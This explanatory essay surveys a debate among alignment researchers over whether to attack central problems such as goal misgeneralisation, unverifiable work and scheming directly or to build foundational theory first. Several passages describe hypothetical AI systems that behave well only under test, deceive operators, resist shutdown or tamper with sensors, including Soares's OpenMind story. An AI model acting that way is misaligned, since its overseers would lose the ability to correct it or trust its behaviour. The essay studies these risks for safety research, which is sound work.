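# Should alignment researchers attack the central problems directly or build related knowledge first?

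## What the disagreement is about

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 461* that present systems are "somewhat aligned", in that they fail in surprising ways but companies have learned to watch for the failures and work on them. He worries about what will happen as people hand more and more AI research to AI systems, and he wants better alignment before those systems start improving their own successors.

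Alignment researchers disagree about whether to attack the problems that will decide if very capable AI can be safe, or to first build the knowledge they would need to do so. People who argue about this often have different problems in mind, and different ideas of what counts as attacking them.

### The candidates for the central problems

The central problems, or "hard bits", are the difficulties that a given researcher thinks somebody must solve before very capable AI can be safe. Researchers don't agree on a list, but four candidates come up often.

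One central problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves well in training but fails in new situations. An agent that has only seen mazes with the exit on the right may simply have learned to go right, and its developers will not find out until it meets a maze with the exit on the left.

Another problem is work that humans cannot check. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, traces the difficulty to a lack of ground truth, which developers have for training only when a person can read a transcript and judge it. A model might write a million lines of software that every reviewer approves because it looks fine. The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model according to people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it depends on the raters recognizing good work. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody’s on the ball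 on AGI alignment*, granted that the method worked pretty well for models at the time, but expected it to break down for superhuman ones because humans would not be able to supervise them reliably.

A system might also behave well only when somebody is testing it. A model that recognises the artificial layout of a safety test could refuse to help with a fraud during the test, then help a customer with the same fraud later. Researchers call this scheming when the model does it to pursue a long-term objective of its own.

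The last candidate, which is more abstract, is that nobody has a clear account of what a goal is. People say that a thermostat, a bacterium and a chess program each aim at something, but no accepted definition would let an engineer find the goal inside a neural network (the kind of program, shaped by training on data, behind current AI) and check whether further training had changed it. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, beliefs and agents are, regardless of what they are made of. Much of it is deconfusion, which tries to make a topic clear enough to think about without constant error before anyone attempts a solution.

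Arb Research, a consultancy that surveys the field every year, keeps a longer list on the page *Orthodox Problems* (2025), adapted from one that David Dalrymple published in 2023 under the name davidad. The reviewers call the problems "noncanonical" and associate them with one view of the field. They also count the research programmes that address each problem, and find 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values but only 6 for the difficulty of building a system that does not resist shutdown or modification.

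Dalrymple has since cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). The same article reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The article itself concludes that alignment isn't solved, but these views show that people now also disagree about whether any central problems remain unsolved.

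### Four positions

The theorists Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), John Wentworth and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen favour direct attack, in which researchers start from a central problem now and try to solve it with the concepts already available. They think most of the field avoids the difficulties that will decide the outcome.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before turning to agent foundations, thinks existing concepts are not good enough and that alignment needs new science like Newton's or Darwin's. On this view, researchers should first build related knowledge, meaning an understanding of minds, learning or neural networks that does not itself solve a central problem but may make one solvable.

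Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind hold a middle position. They do mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. They check whether their understanding is useful by testing it on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks where success would be evidence of progress toward the real goal.

The remaining view is that there is no one central problem to attack, and that safety will come from many partial measures, each lowering the risk from current or near-future systems. Critics call such incremental work "marginalist". The view fits the daily practice of the laboratories. The table on the website of Arb's survey, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind among those doing such work, though a person can do incremental work without believing that it will be enough.

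### Three questions that people run together

"Direct" is ambiguous here because it can refer to three separate questions: whether the target is a hard problem or an easy one, whether researchers approach it directly or build other knowledge first, and whether the method is theory or experiment. Hard targets, indirect routes and theory need not go together, nor do easy targets, direct routes and experiment, as five lines of work from Arb's survey show.

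| Line of work | Target | Route | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Central problems | Indirect | Theory |
| Asymptotic guarantees | A central problem: work that humans cannot check | Direct | Theory |
| Learning dynamics | Central problems | Indirect | Experiment and theory |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Safety problems visible in current models | Direct | Experiment |
| Model psychopathology | Oddities of current models | Indirect | Experiment |

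Researchers on asymptotic guarantees try to prove that a safety procedure would work given enough good data, training time and network capacity. Researchers on learning dynamics study how structure forms inside a network during training. Some use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models with many equivalent parameter settings, such as neural networks, learn from data. Researchers in model psychopathology collect strange failures, such as strings of text that make a language model behave erratically, in the hope that theorists can use them.

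Nanda's team describes pragmatic interpretability, its practical work on current models, as direct. Arb's summary in *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) also describes it as "Directly tackling concrete, safety-critical problems on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board). By the same standard, agent foundations is about as indirect as research can be, because it need not involve any actual AI system, even though it has the most ambitious target. So if a critic complains that the field has stopped working directly on alignment, Nanda's team can answer that it has just started to. They can both be right, because the critic means work on the problems of a future, more capable system, while the team means work on a problem that somebody can measure today.

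The entries in the "Target" column are judgement calls, and Nanda's team might well contest theirs. Under pragmatic interpretability, Arb lists a study in which researchers audited language models for hidden objectives. A model with a hidden objective looks a lot like a small version of the model that behaves well only under test. We need evidence to tell whether we can learn about the large version from the small one, and calling the work easy does not settle that question.

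Individual researchers don't divide neatly into two sides either. Wentworth is one of the most vocal advocates of working on hard problems, but his own programme, natural abstractions, takes an indirect route by seeking a general theory of how minds form concepts. Benson-Tilsen also favours hard problems, and wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025). Yet a commenter on *Abstract advice* criticised him for comparing some research in the style of agent foundations to "mathematicians screwing around", and urged him to debate one of its practitioners. He replied that he would be glad to, but didn't know whether they actually disagreed. Researchers can agree that a problem is central and still disagree about whether a particular body of theory will help solve it.

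### Working backward and working forward

Researchers also disagree about how to choose their next project. Backward chaining means choosing research by reasoning back from the final goal. Suppose the goal is an AI system that outperforms its overseers and still does what they intended. The overseers would need some way to judge work they cannot follow. One way would be to look inside the system for its reason for producing that work. To do that, they would have to be able to recognise a reason among the network's numbers, so the researcher starts by trying to find one in a small model. When written out, such a chain is a theory of change, which is an account of how a piece of research would lead to the desired outcome.

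Forward chaining means following what looks interesting or tractable now. Research on emergent misalignment can work this way. Researchers found that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow antisocial task could make it give harmful advice and resist shutdown in unrelated settings. Others can investigate an odd result like this without first deciding which central problem it will help solve. Arb's reviewers list 17 outputs on emergent misalignment and describe a "stream of exciting work".

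A plan made by backward chaining fails if any of its steps is wrong, and in alignment the steps are guesses about systems that do not exist yet. Forward chaining keeps the researcher close to things that work, but it may not lead anywhere near the goal. The choice between the two only partly matches the four positions. Someone who wants to understand minds first can arrive at that plan by backward chaining (a solution requires a theory of goals, which requires a theory of learning) and then spend years following whatever looks most interesting about learning.

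### The size and make-up of the field

Only a few theorists worked on alignment in its first decade or so. MIRI dates from 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005, and McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimates that each had about ten technical researchers. He finds that the field grew slowly from 2010 to 2020 and rapidly afterwards, with most of the later growth in empirical work on language models at AI companies, universities and new non-profits. Both institutions have since left technical research. McAleese gives 2024 as the closing year for each, and his second table lists MIRI as an advocacy group of five.

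He estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025. In 2022 he estimated 300. This category is wider than alignment and also includes work on security and misuse. The curve he fits to 2010 through 2025 rises by 21% a year. Another 500 or so people work on policy, governance and advocacy.

These figures are rough because McAleese found organisations with the help of an AI search tool and then estimated the staff of each from its website. His technical table lists Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. Overall, though, he probably undercounts. An academic pointed out in the comments that he counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations and misses everyone who does the same work under another label, and McAleese agreed.

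Counts of safety staff inside the companies depend even more on definitions. McAleese credits OpenAI with 15 technical safety researchers. In March 2026 Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". An anonymous summary of her column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, gives her count as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 are at OpenAI. That is about thirteen times McAleese's figure from half a year earlier, because the two writers counted different jobs. Mentat notes that the column doesn't define "safety".

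The best guide to the split among approaches is Arb's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series. It has about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before, an increase the reviewers attribute both to growth and to a more thorough search. They estimate that more than 500 people "in some sense" do iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs and is mostly done by the companies' own training teams. They estimate that 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering networks and 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability, while most of the theoretical programmes have between 1 and 10 people each. The reviewers give no figure for agent foundations, but the active groups that McAleese lists under that heading have 8 people in total, a little over 1% of his overall count. His interpretability groups have 122, but that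 figure counts all 40 of his Anthropic researchers as interpretability staff.

Arb's numbers also call for some caution. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and someone from AE Studio, one of the organisations covered, complained in the comments that the titles listed for its work were made up. The reviewers also admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone can already write a paper about. That bias would hide early theoretical work most. Even allowing for these flaws, 8 people is a small share of the field.

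### One researcher's choice and the field's

A complaint about those proportions concerns the research portfolio, meaning how a field or funder divides people and money among approaches that may each fail. It is not yet advice to any individual researcher. Suppose a researcher thinks interpretability is three times as promising as agent foundations and would like the field divided three to one. On McAleese's count, the actual ratio is about fifteen to one. She may then do more good as the ninth person in agent foundations than as the 123rd in interpretability, if early members of a group add more than late ones and she is equally good at both. The second condition is a big assumption, because many people who can run good experiments on language models would produce nothing of value in mathematical philosophy, and vice versa.

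When people confuse the two levels, their arguments don't answer each other. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, takes it as given that streetlighting (working on a problem because progress is easy there, not because it matters most) has mostly won out in the alignment field. He concedes that most researchers have some story about why their own work is an exception, or why working on easier problems is right for them. Many of those stories could be true, and the field as a whole could still put far too much of its effort into easier problems. Benson-Tilsen considers the core problems the important technical ones, but he opens his advice on solving them by telling readers that he doesn't especially think they should try, because the work is very hard and he thinks it matters more that somebody stops research on making AI more capable.

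## The case for working on the central problems now

Advocates of direct attack argue that the field neglects the central problems. They think most alignment plans would leave these problems unsolved even if every plan worked as intended, and that the way the field funds and rewards people will perpetuate the neglect. None of them claims that direct attack has gone well so far. Soares worked on the alignment problem for a few years and writes that he failed, and Benson-Tilsen worked on it for about a decade.

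### Why capabilities might outrun alignment

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that the hard parts are more technical than moral, because it seems to him harder to aim a very capable system at anything at all than to choose where to aim it. He also says people misread his pessimism. He considers alignment about as hard as mastering an ordinary scientific field, which humanity has done many times, but people would probably have to master this one before they had spent much time with what they were studying.

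The hard bit Soares cares about most is that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He predicts that at some point a team will train a system whose skills carry over to fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough for it to threaten the world more or less alone. The team need not have trained it for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon even though our ancestors had no practice at rocketry. Soares calls this jump the "sharp left turn". A system could make it by improving its own design, but he has in mind something broader, the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack.

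He then predicts that the good behaviour developers instilled before the jump will not survive it, citing human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured ancestors with higher inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those who left more copies of their genes, directly or through relatives. Those ancestors came to want food and sex rather than fitness itself, which had much the same result before contraception. When people became clever enough to understand fitness, they did not start pursuing it, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

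Soares argues that skills carry over when goals do not because many different training tasks push a system toward the same habits of accurate thinking. The same logic underlies all of those tasks. Nothing comparable pushes the system toward its developers' goals, since it can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, attributes the difference to feedback. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the belief. But if the system's goal differs from the developers' goal only in situations that were never tested, training does not correct the goal.

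Some safety training may also stop working as AI systems become more capable. Whatever a system is trying to do, it can usually do more of it if it stays switched on. Developers who train it to accept shutdown are therefore teaching it an exception to otherwise sound reasoning. Yudkowsky compares this to teaching a system arithmetic but also that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on problems like those in training, but he expects it to fail on new ones.

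Soares combines these points in a story about a company called OpenMind. Its engineers train a system in games and simulations to pursue an objective they describe in English, let certain characters remove it from a game, and avoid strip-mining in Minecraft. It learns to answer moral questions as well as any others, and the engineers conclude that alignment was easy. Then its abilities start to generalise. Its training against wishful thinking carries over, because accurate beliefs help with everything, but its training to accept shutdown fails, and it begins to deceive the operators where deception is useful.

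The story shows why well-behaved models do not reassure Soares and why his view is hard to test. He anticipates the charge that it is unfalsifiable. He expects that people already have most of the advance evidence they will get, and he admits that this is inconvenient. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a left turn, but he cannot say in advance what those thresholds are.

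The evolutionary evidence is thin too, since it consists of one case. Developers can look ahead and adjust their training, which natural selection could not do, and Soares grants that this gives them a better chance. He mentions other replies, for example that culture gave humans their advantage and that no single AI system could gain a similar advantage in a world that already has culture. He declines to argue the point and says that disbelieving in a hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it, which is true whether or not the problem exists.

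### Testing a plan against the hard bit

Soares reviews more than a dozen research plans in a companion essay, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. For each plan, he asks what people would know if it succeeded on its own terms. If they still would not know how to keep a system aimed at a chosen goal through the left turn, he counts the plan as missing the hard bit.

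Soares begins with a proposal from Owen Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors to build AI systems that tell the truth. In Soares's paraphrase, developers could ask such a system whether it was plotting to deceive them and, if so, how to fix that. Soares asks how they would make the system truthful and keep it that way. The proposal would help with the hard bit only if something made truthfulness more likely than other good traits to survive the jump in capability, and he has not seen anyone say what that would be.

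To show how much this takes for granted, he replaces truth with something simpler. Suppose that developers want a system to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Anyone who succeeded would cause a catastrophe, but the goal is useful as a test because it is so easy to state. Diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice. The developers also do not have to make the system corrigible, which means willing to let its operators correct it or shut it down. (An older test case of Yudkowsky's does require that. The system has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells, and then do nothing else.)

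Soares thinks people have basically no idea how to build the diamond-maker. People could train a system to produce diamond-like things in many environments, but he would expect it to pursue something else after the left turn, much as humans came to use birth control even though evolution had selected them for reproducing. So anyone who could keep a very capable system making diamonds would have made an enormous advance, even though nobody wants the diamonds.

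Truth is harder to define as a goal than diamond. Developers would have to specify what the system communicated, what the operators came to believe, and which ways of translating an alien concept into a human one count as manipulation. They would also have to solve every problem that makes the diamond case hard. Soares concludes that the proposal amounts to wishing the tricky problems were already solved.

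Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that truthful AI was never meant to address the hard bit. He accepted that Soares could criticise him for choosing other work, but not for missing the point. He hoped that truthful systems would leave society better able to handle hard challenges, including alignment, and he agreed that the field would be healthier if more people worked on the central problems. Soares was therefore right that the proposal did not address the hard bit, but this does not settle whether it was worth pursuing.

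His test is a stronger objection to plans whose supporters do hope to solve the problem. One is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even where people cannot check. In the version Soares discusses, developers train a second system to read out the first one's knowledge, so that they can catch the first contemplating deception and train the habit away. He objects that the second system may no longer be able to interpret the first once the first starts thinking in new concepts. If it still can, it must have become about as capable as the first, and the developers have to keep it honest, which returns them to the problem of building truthful AI.

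Soares counts nine or more alignment plans that either assume the central problem away or hope to avoid it. He thinks about three lines of work supported by MIRI do confront it, along with Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, and perhaps interpretability if its practitioners were ambitious enough. He praises interpretability and wants more of it. But for interpretability to solve the central problem, the tools would have to work on the difficult concepts of a system whose capabilities had already jumped, the system would have to be of a kind that people can direct, and their understanding would have to be deep enough to direct it. He doubts that any of these conditions would be met.

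Soares does not expect natural abstractions to succeed either, so a plan can pass his test without his believing it will work. He would start to think the odds were good if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated plans of this kind, even if he doubted each one. A reader can accept this argument about the research portfolio without sharing his opinion of any particular programme. But the reader does have to share his view of the sharp left turn, because if capability grows gradually enough for developers to notice and repair failures, several of the plans he rejects were aimed at the right thing.

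Soares warns that the dialogues in the essay are imaginary and probably misrepresent people. The survey also has gaps. One commenter was baffled that nobody discussed his own design for an agent that provably would not try to kill everyone if its operators set one parameter high enough, though he conceded that nobody could run the design as it stands. Soares's own forecast is the strongest point against direct attack. At the previous decade's rate of progress, he would expect the MIRI-supported directions to take a century to yield an understanding of minds good enough to align them. He hopes that early breakthroughs would speed up the work, or that fifty people would do better than the three to six then working.

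### One critical try

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks it would be fatal to wait until better systems make the hard part of alignment easier to study. His *AGI Ruin* lists 43 reasons to expect very capable AI to kill everyone. Most of the danger it describes arises because developers have to get alignment right the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned, since nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

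He thinks the problem can be solved. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice, he thinks they could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. Scientists normally find such ideas by getting things wrong for decades. He also sets a low standard for success, and would accept a system that performed some decisive task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

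Yudkowsky expects many alignment problems to appear late, so having only one try at alignment matters more than it would if they appeared early, in weak systems. Scheming is one of these late problems. He says that, knowing nothing else, one might guess that it appears about midway through the sequence of problems. About half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would then appear only after systems had begun to scheme. Researchers can try to provoke late problems early, in a laboratory. He grants that this helps if they foresee the right problems, manage to produce them, and find fixes that still work on the real systems.

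On this view, a researcher who works through the faults of current models may do good work for years without encountering the fault that matters. Yudkowsky believes most of the field has settled for this. He writes that almost all of its members work on problems where they can "appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success". He also argues that the field cannot tell real progress from apparent progress, so a billion dollars would mostly fund research that doesn't help.

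He offers no data for this charge. It also fits poorly with a call to attack the central problems directly, because he says in the same paragraph that the lethal problems are "in fact out of reach". If so, the researchers who avoid them have judged their own prospects correctly. Soares and Wentworth are more useful to anyone choosing a project, since they think some people can make progress.

### Why researchers end up on easier problems

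Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* describes two mechanisms by which a field full of people who care about the outcome could drift away from the problems that determine it. The larger mechanism is selection.

Alice and Bob are new to alignment. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge questions too difficult to judge unaided. He gets some small results, feels that he is making progress, and continues. If Alice had stayed, her funders would have noticed that she had no results. Bob's funders can see his results, but nobody can easily measure how much they improve humanity's chances of survival. After this happens enough times, most of the remaining researchers work on projects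 like Bob's.

Nobody in the story is lazy or dishonest, and the mechanism is believable because Alice's decision is sensible. Wentworth points out that the same process would operate if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. So although selection can explain why a field would be streetlighting, we have to look at the field's work to find out whether it is.

He thinks selection also operates on companies' strategies. For example, the head of an AI company who wants to build AGI first, and also needs a safety plan, hears from two respected thinkers. One thinks alignment is incompatible with racing, while the other has a view that, interpreted loosely, might permit it. The company adopts the second view, and a version even more favorable to racing spreads among the staff.

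Selection acts on people after they have chosen a problem. To explain why newcomers choose easy ones, Wentworth describes a reflex he calls flinching away. In his example, Carol is also working on ELK, and she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to observe it. If a system controls what the cameras show, its operators may never learn that something went wrong, and then they can't correct the mistake, check a proposed solution or produce a reliable training signal. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the real core of ELK. But she sees no starting point, and within seconds her mind goes back to something easier.

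She finds her reasons afterwards. She may add an assumption that removes the difficulty and say the problem is impossible without that assumption. She may say that an easier version is useful marginal progress, or that her work will make near-term systems safe enough to solve the harder problems for her. Wentworth thinks that most often she does not consider the question, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He sees little point in refuting any particular reason, since she will find another.

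This is easy to recognise as a description of how it feels to face a hard problem, but it is much less reliable as a diagnosis of other people, because it treats every defence of easier work as a symptom. Some of the reasons on Wentworth's list are serious proposals. For example, whether near-term AI systems can help to align their successors depends on those systems, not on the psychology of the person who raises the question.

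Wentworth's remedy is to bring in people who can see a way into the hard problems. Such people don't avoid these problems, and they have results to show for their time, so they aren't selected out of the field. He says physicists in particular tend to see a way in where others don't. He puts the necessary ability and technical knowledge at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself and doesn't care about the credential. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, because the clubs mostly attract fairly typical science and engineering students. He has tried to train people and has concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would also like the physicists to form a community largely separate from the present field,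 so that they are rewarded for different things.

When commenters questioned whether alignment demands that sort of intelligence, Wentworth said he mainly meant how much applied mathematics the physicists know. He said people usually start making progress on a problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know and borrowing the tools. This makes the proposal more plausible, and it also means that determined people could learn much of what they need on their own.

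Yudkowsky had already argued against a similar idea in *AGI Ruin*, which rejects paying celebrated geniuses from other fields to work on alignment. He argues that they proved themselves in fields where results quickly show who is right, and that they may do much worse without that feedback. Physics postdocs are less celebrated, but they also come from a field with experiments. Wentworth's evidence that they would cope is his impression of the people at ILIAD, a theory conference where he saw researchers with ideas about the core problems and work under way. But those people had chosen to attend, so his impression is little evidence about physicists in general.

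### Proposing and breaking whole designs

A new researcher with the right background still needs somewhere to start. Benson-Tilsen's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* recommends a game called Builder/Breaker. The player proposes a design for an AI system that would be both useful and safe, then looks for the fundamental reason it cannot work. He tells beginners to break about five proposals, do other things, invent one or two of their own and break those, and then break some more from the literature. He wants them to do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would.

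Players can apply the game to one component, such as a decision procedure that never plans far ahead. Benson-Tilsen prefers that beginners start with complete designs, because otherwise they "won't learn about shell games". He does not explain the phrase, but going by the fairground trick, he probably means that someone studying one component can always assume another will handle the difficulty, while someone studying the other assumes the reverse. Soares's treatment of ELK is an example. The reader seems to make the capable system safe when people look only at that system, but when they look at the whole design, they find that the reader needs the property it was supposed to guarantee.

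When a design fails, he wants the researcher to draw a bold lesson from it, of the form "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to refute it. Someone who has learned little about minds from a chess program might conjecture that nothing so unlike a mind will teach them much. The conjecture may well be wrong, but he wants people to have a hypothesis they can test and discard, so that they don't spend years relying on an assumption they never examined.

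The method gives researchers a kind of feedback that is scarce in alignment, since they can find a fatal flaw in an afternoon without any computing. But a long list of broken designs, though it narrows the search, does not necessarily lead to a working one, and a researcher who is too sure what an AI system must be like will reject good designs along with bad ones. Benson-Tilsen says he wrote his advice quickly, and he offers no evidence for it. He has mentored a number of people "with unknown success". He compares alignment to reaching the Moon with ancient Greek technology, and says that neither he nor anyone he knows of has found the approach that would get there.

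He acknowledges that funding, jobs and collaborators are scarce for people working on the most important problems. He calls these problems "illegible" because others can't easily see what the problem is or whether someone is making progress on it. In the comments he says that, as a compromise, he has suggested to perhaps ten people that they take an ordinary job, spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, and do more if it goes well. He doesn't know whether this has worked for anyone, apart perhaps from a few who ended up at MIRI, himself included. He suspects that people usually absorb the opinions of their workplace instead. He thinks the obvious way to find out whether someone can contribute is to pay them for one to four years of independent investigation, which is expensive for everybody.

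### What Wentworth's critics said

Wentworth's essay drew a long argument in the comments on LessWrong, where he published it, and more replies when readers later reviewed the forum's 2024 posts. One reviewer scored it −4 and wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability".

Suppose that solving problem A would be worth ten times as much as solving problem B, but a researcher has a one in a thousand chance of solving A and a one in twenty chance of solving B. Working on B then has five times the expected value. Wentworth can reply that A is a bottleneck, so a solution to B is worth nothing while A remains unsolved. Choosing the more tractable problem makes sense when partial successes add up, but not when one unsolved problem makes the other solutions worthless. The disagreement is therefore partly about how AI is likely to go wrong,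 so no general rule for choosing projects will settle it.

The bottleneck reply also works only if researchers know which problem is A. A commenter pointed out that theorists' lists of core problems differ, and that Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment theorist, had published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. If most people are wrong about what the hard part is, those who refuse to be distracted may spend years on the wrong problem. The commenter guessed that alignment researchers had lost as much to such stubbornness as to streetlighting. Wentworth's essay doesn't address this risk.

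Leo Gao accepted that most work on current models is streetlighting but denied that this condemns the field. He argued that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. He also said that progress on a hard problem often does not look like an attack on its core. His main example was neural networks. Critics used to say, fairly, that these programs only matched surface patterns, but they wrongly concluded that the programs made no progress on real intelligence.

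Wentworth agreed that a field can be 90% rubbish and still advance, but he worried that in alignment the rubbish also wins attention and followers. Gao replied that this had been true of AI research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and almost nobody noticed the paper that showed how predictably language models improve with size. Wentworth also proposed testing work that does not attack the core directly by asking whether it will still be relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem and much else has changed. Gao thought interpretability might pass, and Wentworth more or less agreed. He dismissed Gao's other examples, such as work on overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, but then made an exception for singular learning theory.

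This exchange is more informative than the essay that prompted it, because the two men were judging actual research. Wentworth had left such judgements out of the essay, explaining that answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages. He referred readers to his earlier series of critiques and to Soares's survey, and apologised for speculating about what went on in people's heads. The reviewer who gave the essay −4 found that the linked material did not sufficiently explain Wentworth's view. Another complained of "armchair psychologizing" about the supposed mental defects of people who disagree with Wentworth. A third liked the accounts of streetlighting and flinching and gave the essay +4, but doubted that researchers need to reason back from one big problem.

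People disagree about whether researchers really flinch from the central problems. A commenter who knew people at several safety organisations said that nearly all of them claimed to be working on the big problem, and that about 90% were doing work that looked good by that standard. Someone else replied that a few years earlier, researchers would openly say that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to make a living. Both were describing people they knew, so their reports are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

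Wentworth's claim that student clubs are the main entry point to the field is easier to check, and it looks wrong at least for MATS, a mentoring programme that many new alignment researchers pass through. A commenter with figures from MATS wrote that only about 20% of participants in its last four or so rounds had been undergraduates. About half of those accepted were students of any kind, and the rest were working professionals. In the latest round, student groups came last among the six main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an online course, LessWrong and a careers service. The figures don't show how many participants could make progress on a core problem, which was Wentworth's deeper concern, and a working professional may know no more applied mathematics than a student.

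Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's objection is harder for Wentworth to dismiss, because Gietelink Oldenziel helped to organise ILIAD. He shared some of the worries about the field and was flattered by the praise, but he did not want the conference drawn into what he called a culture war. In a mocking letter in the style of Wentworth's parables, he suggested that Wentworth had provocatively dismissed other people's work instead of making the effort to understand it. He also defended a range of mainstream work, including debate, attempts to break a network's activity into readable parts, and alarming demonstrations, which he thought probably influence policy more than long conceptual essays do. He considers mathematical theory neglected and possibly crucial, but he thinks it may come too late or fail outright while more ordinary methods work. He also thinks that blanket contempt makes it harder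 to win support for theory.

When challenged, defenders of direct attack conceded that less direct work could succeed given enough time. Wentworth told Gao that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Benson-Tilsen went further and said that the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by collective streetlighting (working where progress is easiest), though he thought it would take a really long time.

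## The case for understanding minds and learning first

Nobody can define what it would mean for a neural network to have diamonds as its goal, though a chemist could define exactly what Soares's diamond-maker is supposed to make. Suppose engineers train a system to make diamonds and it later starts making something else. It may have lost its goal, or had a slightly different one all along, or "goal" may be the wrong word for whatever steered it. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and engineers who can't tell which is right won't know which repair to make.

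People who want to understand minds first think that most attempts on the central problems propose designs whose key words ("goal", "value", "agent") have no agreed meaning, so researchers can't agree on whether a design has failed or what its failure shows. They consider a direct attack premature because nobody can yet state the problem precisely. Benson-Tilsen favours working on hard problems, but he writes in the comments on *Abstract advice* that researchers have basically not addressed even the question of what values are. He thinks there has been little discussion so far and that most of it has missed the right question.

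### Firing a cannonball around the Earth

Yudkowsky illustrated the argument in 2018 with a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, set in a world where people have aircraft and are thinking about rockets, but have not discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares its initials with Yudkowsky's own institute. She tells a sceptical visitor, Alfonso, that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon, and that pointing its nose at the Moon and pressing the button will not get it there.

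Alfonso has many suggestions, such as aiming at where the Moon is going to be, or adding fins and steering along the way. When Beth asks him to describe his rocket's path in more detail, he says real winds vary too much for that. She then asks about a simplified rocket, and he says he doesn't believe in her method. She complains that ideas like his are too vague for anyone to show they are wrong, so the field can't build on them.

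Her own research looks irrelevant to him. She wants to know how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling a perfectly round, airless Earth. She knows that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. But anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball question easy, so it worries her that she can't answer it.

The cannonball problem comes from Newton and can now be solved in a few lines. A ball falls about 4.9 metres in its first second. Because the Earth is round, the ground drops 4.9 metres below a level straight line over about 7.9 kilometres. A ball travelling sideways at 7.9 kilometres per second therefore falls as fast as the ground curves away, and never lands. A body moving at speed *v* around a circle of radius *R* must accelerate toward the centre at *v*²/*R*. Near the ground, gravity accelerates the ball at *g*, so *v* = √(*gR*) = √(9.81 × 6,371,000), or about 7,900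 metres per second. The ball returns to the cannon after about 84 minutes.

The speed at which a cannonball would circle the Earth instead of landing is easy to calculate. But to think of looking for it, a person has to believe that a moving ball needs no push to keep going, and that the pull that makes it drop can also bend its path into a circle. Someone who thinks heavy things simply return to the ground would expect a bigger cannon to throw the ball farther, and would have no reason to look for such a speed. Gunners could have collected range tables for centuries without suspecting that it existed.

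Beth's problems stand for MIRI's. Her "tiling positions" problem is a pun on tiling agents, MIRI's name for the problem of how an agent could be confident that the successors it builds will behave as it would. Her work on adding up many tiny vectors, the beginnings of calculus, stands for the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. People often asked MIRI what disaster would follow if it left such problems unsolved. An earlier essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, compares this to asking what bad thing happens to your rocket if you don't develop calculus. No pilot would crash because he added up vectors too slowly, but nobody could have planned the flight without calculus.

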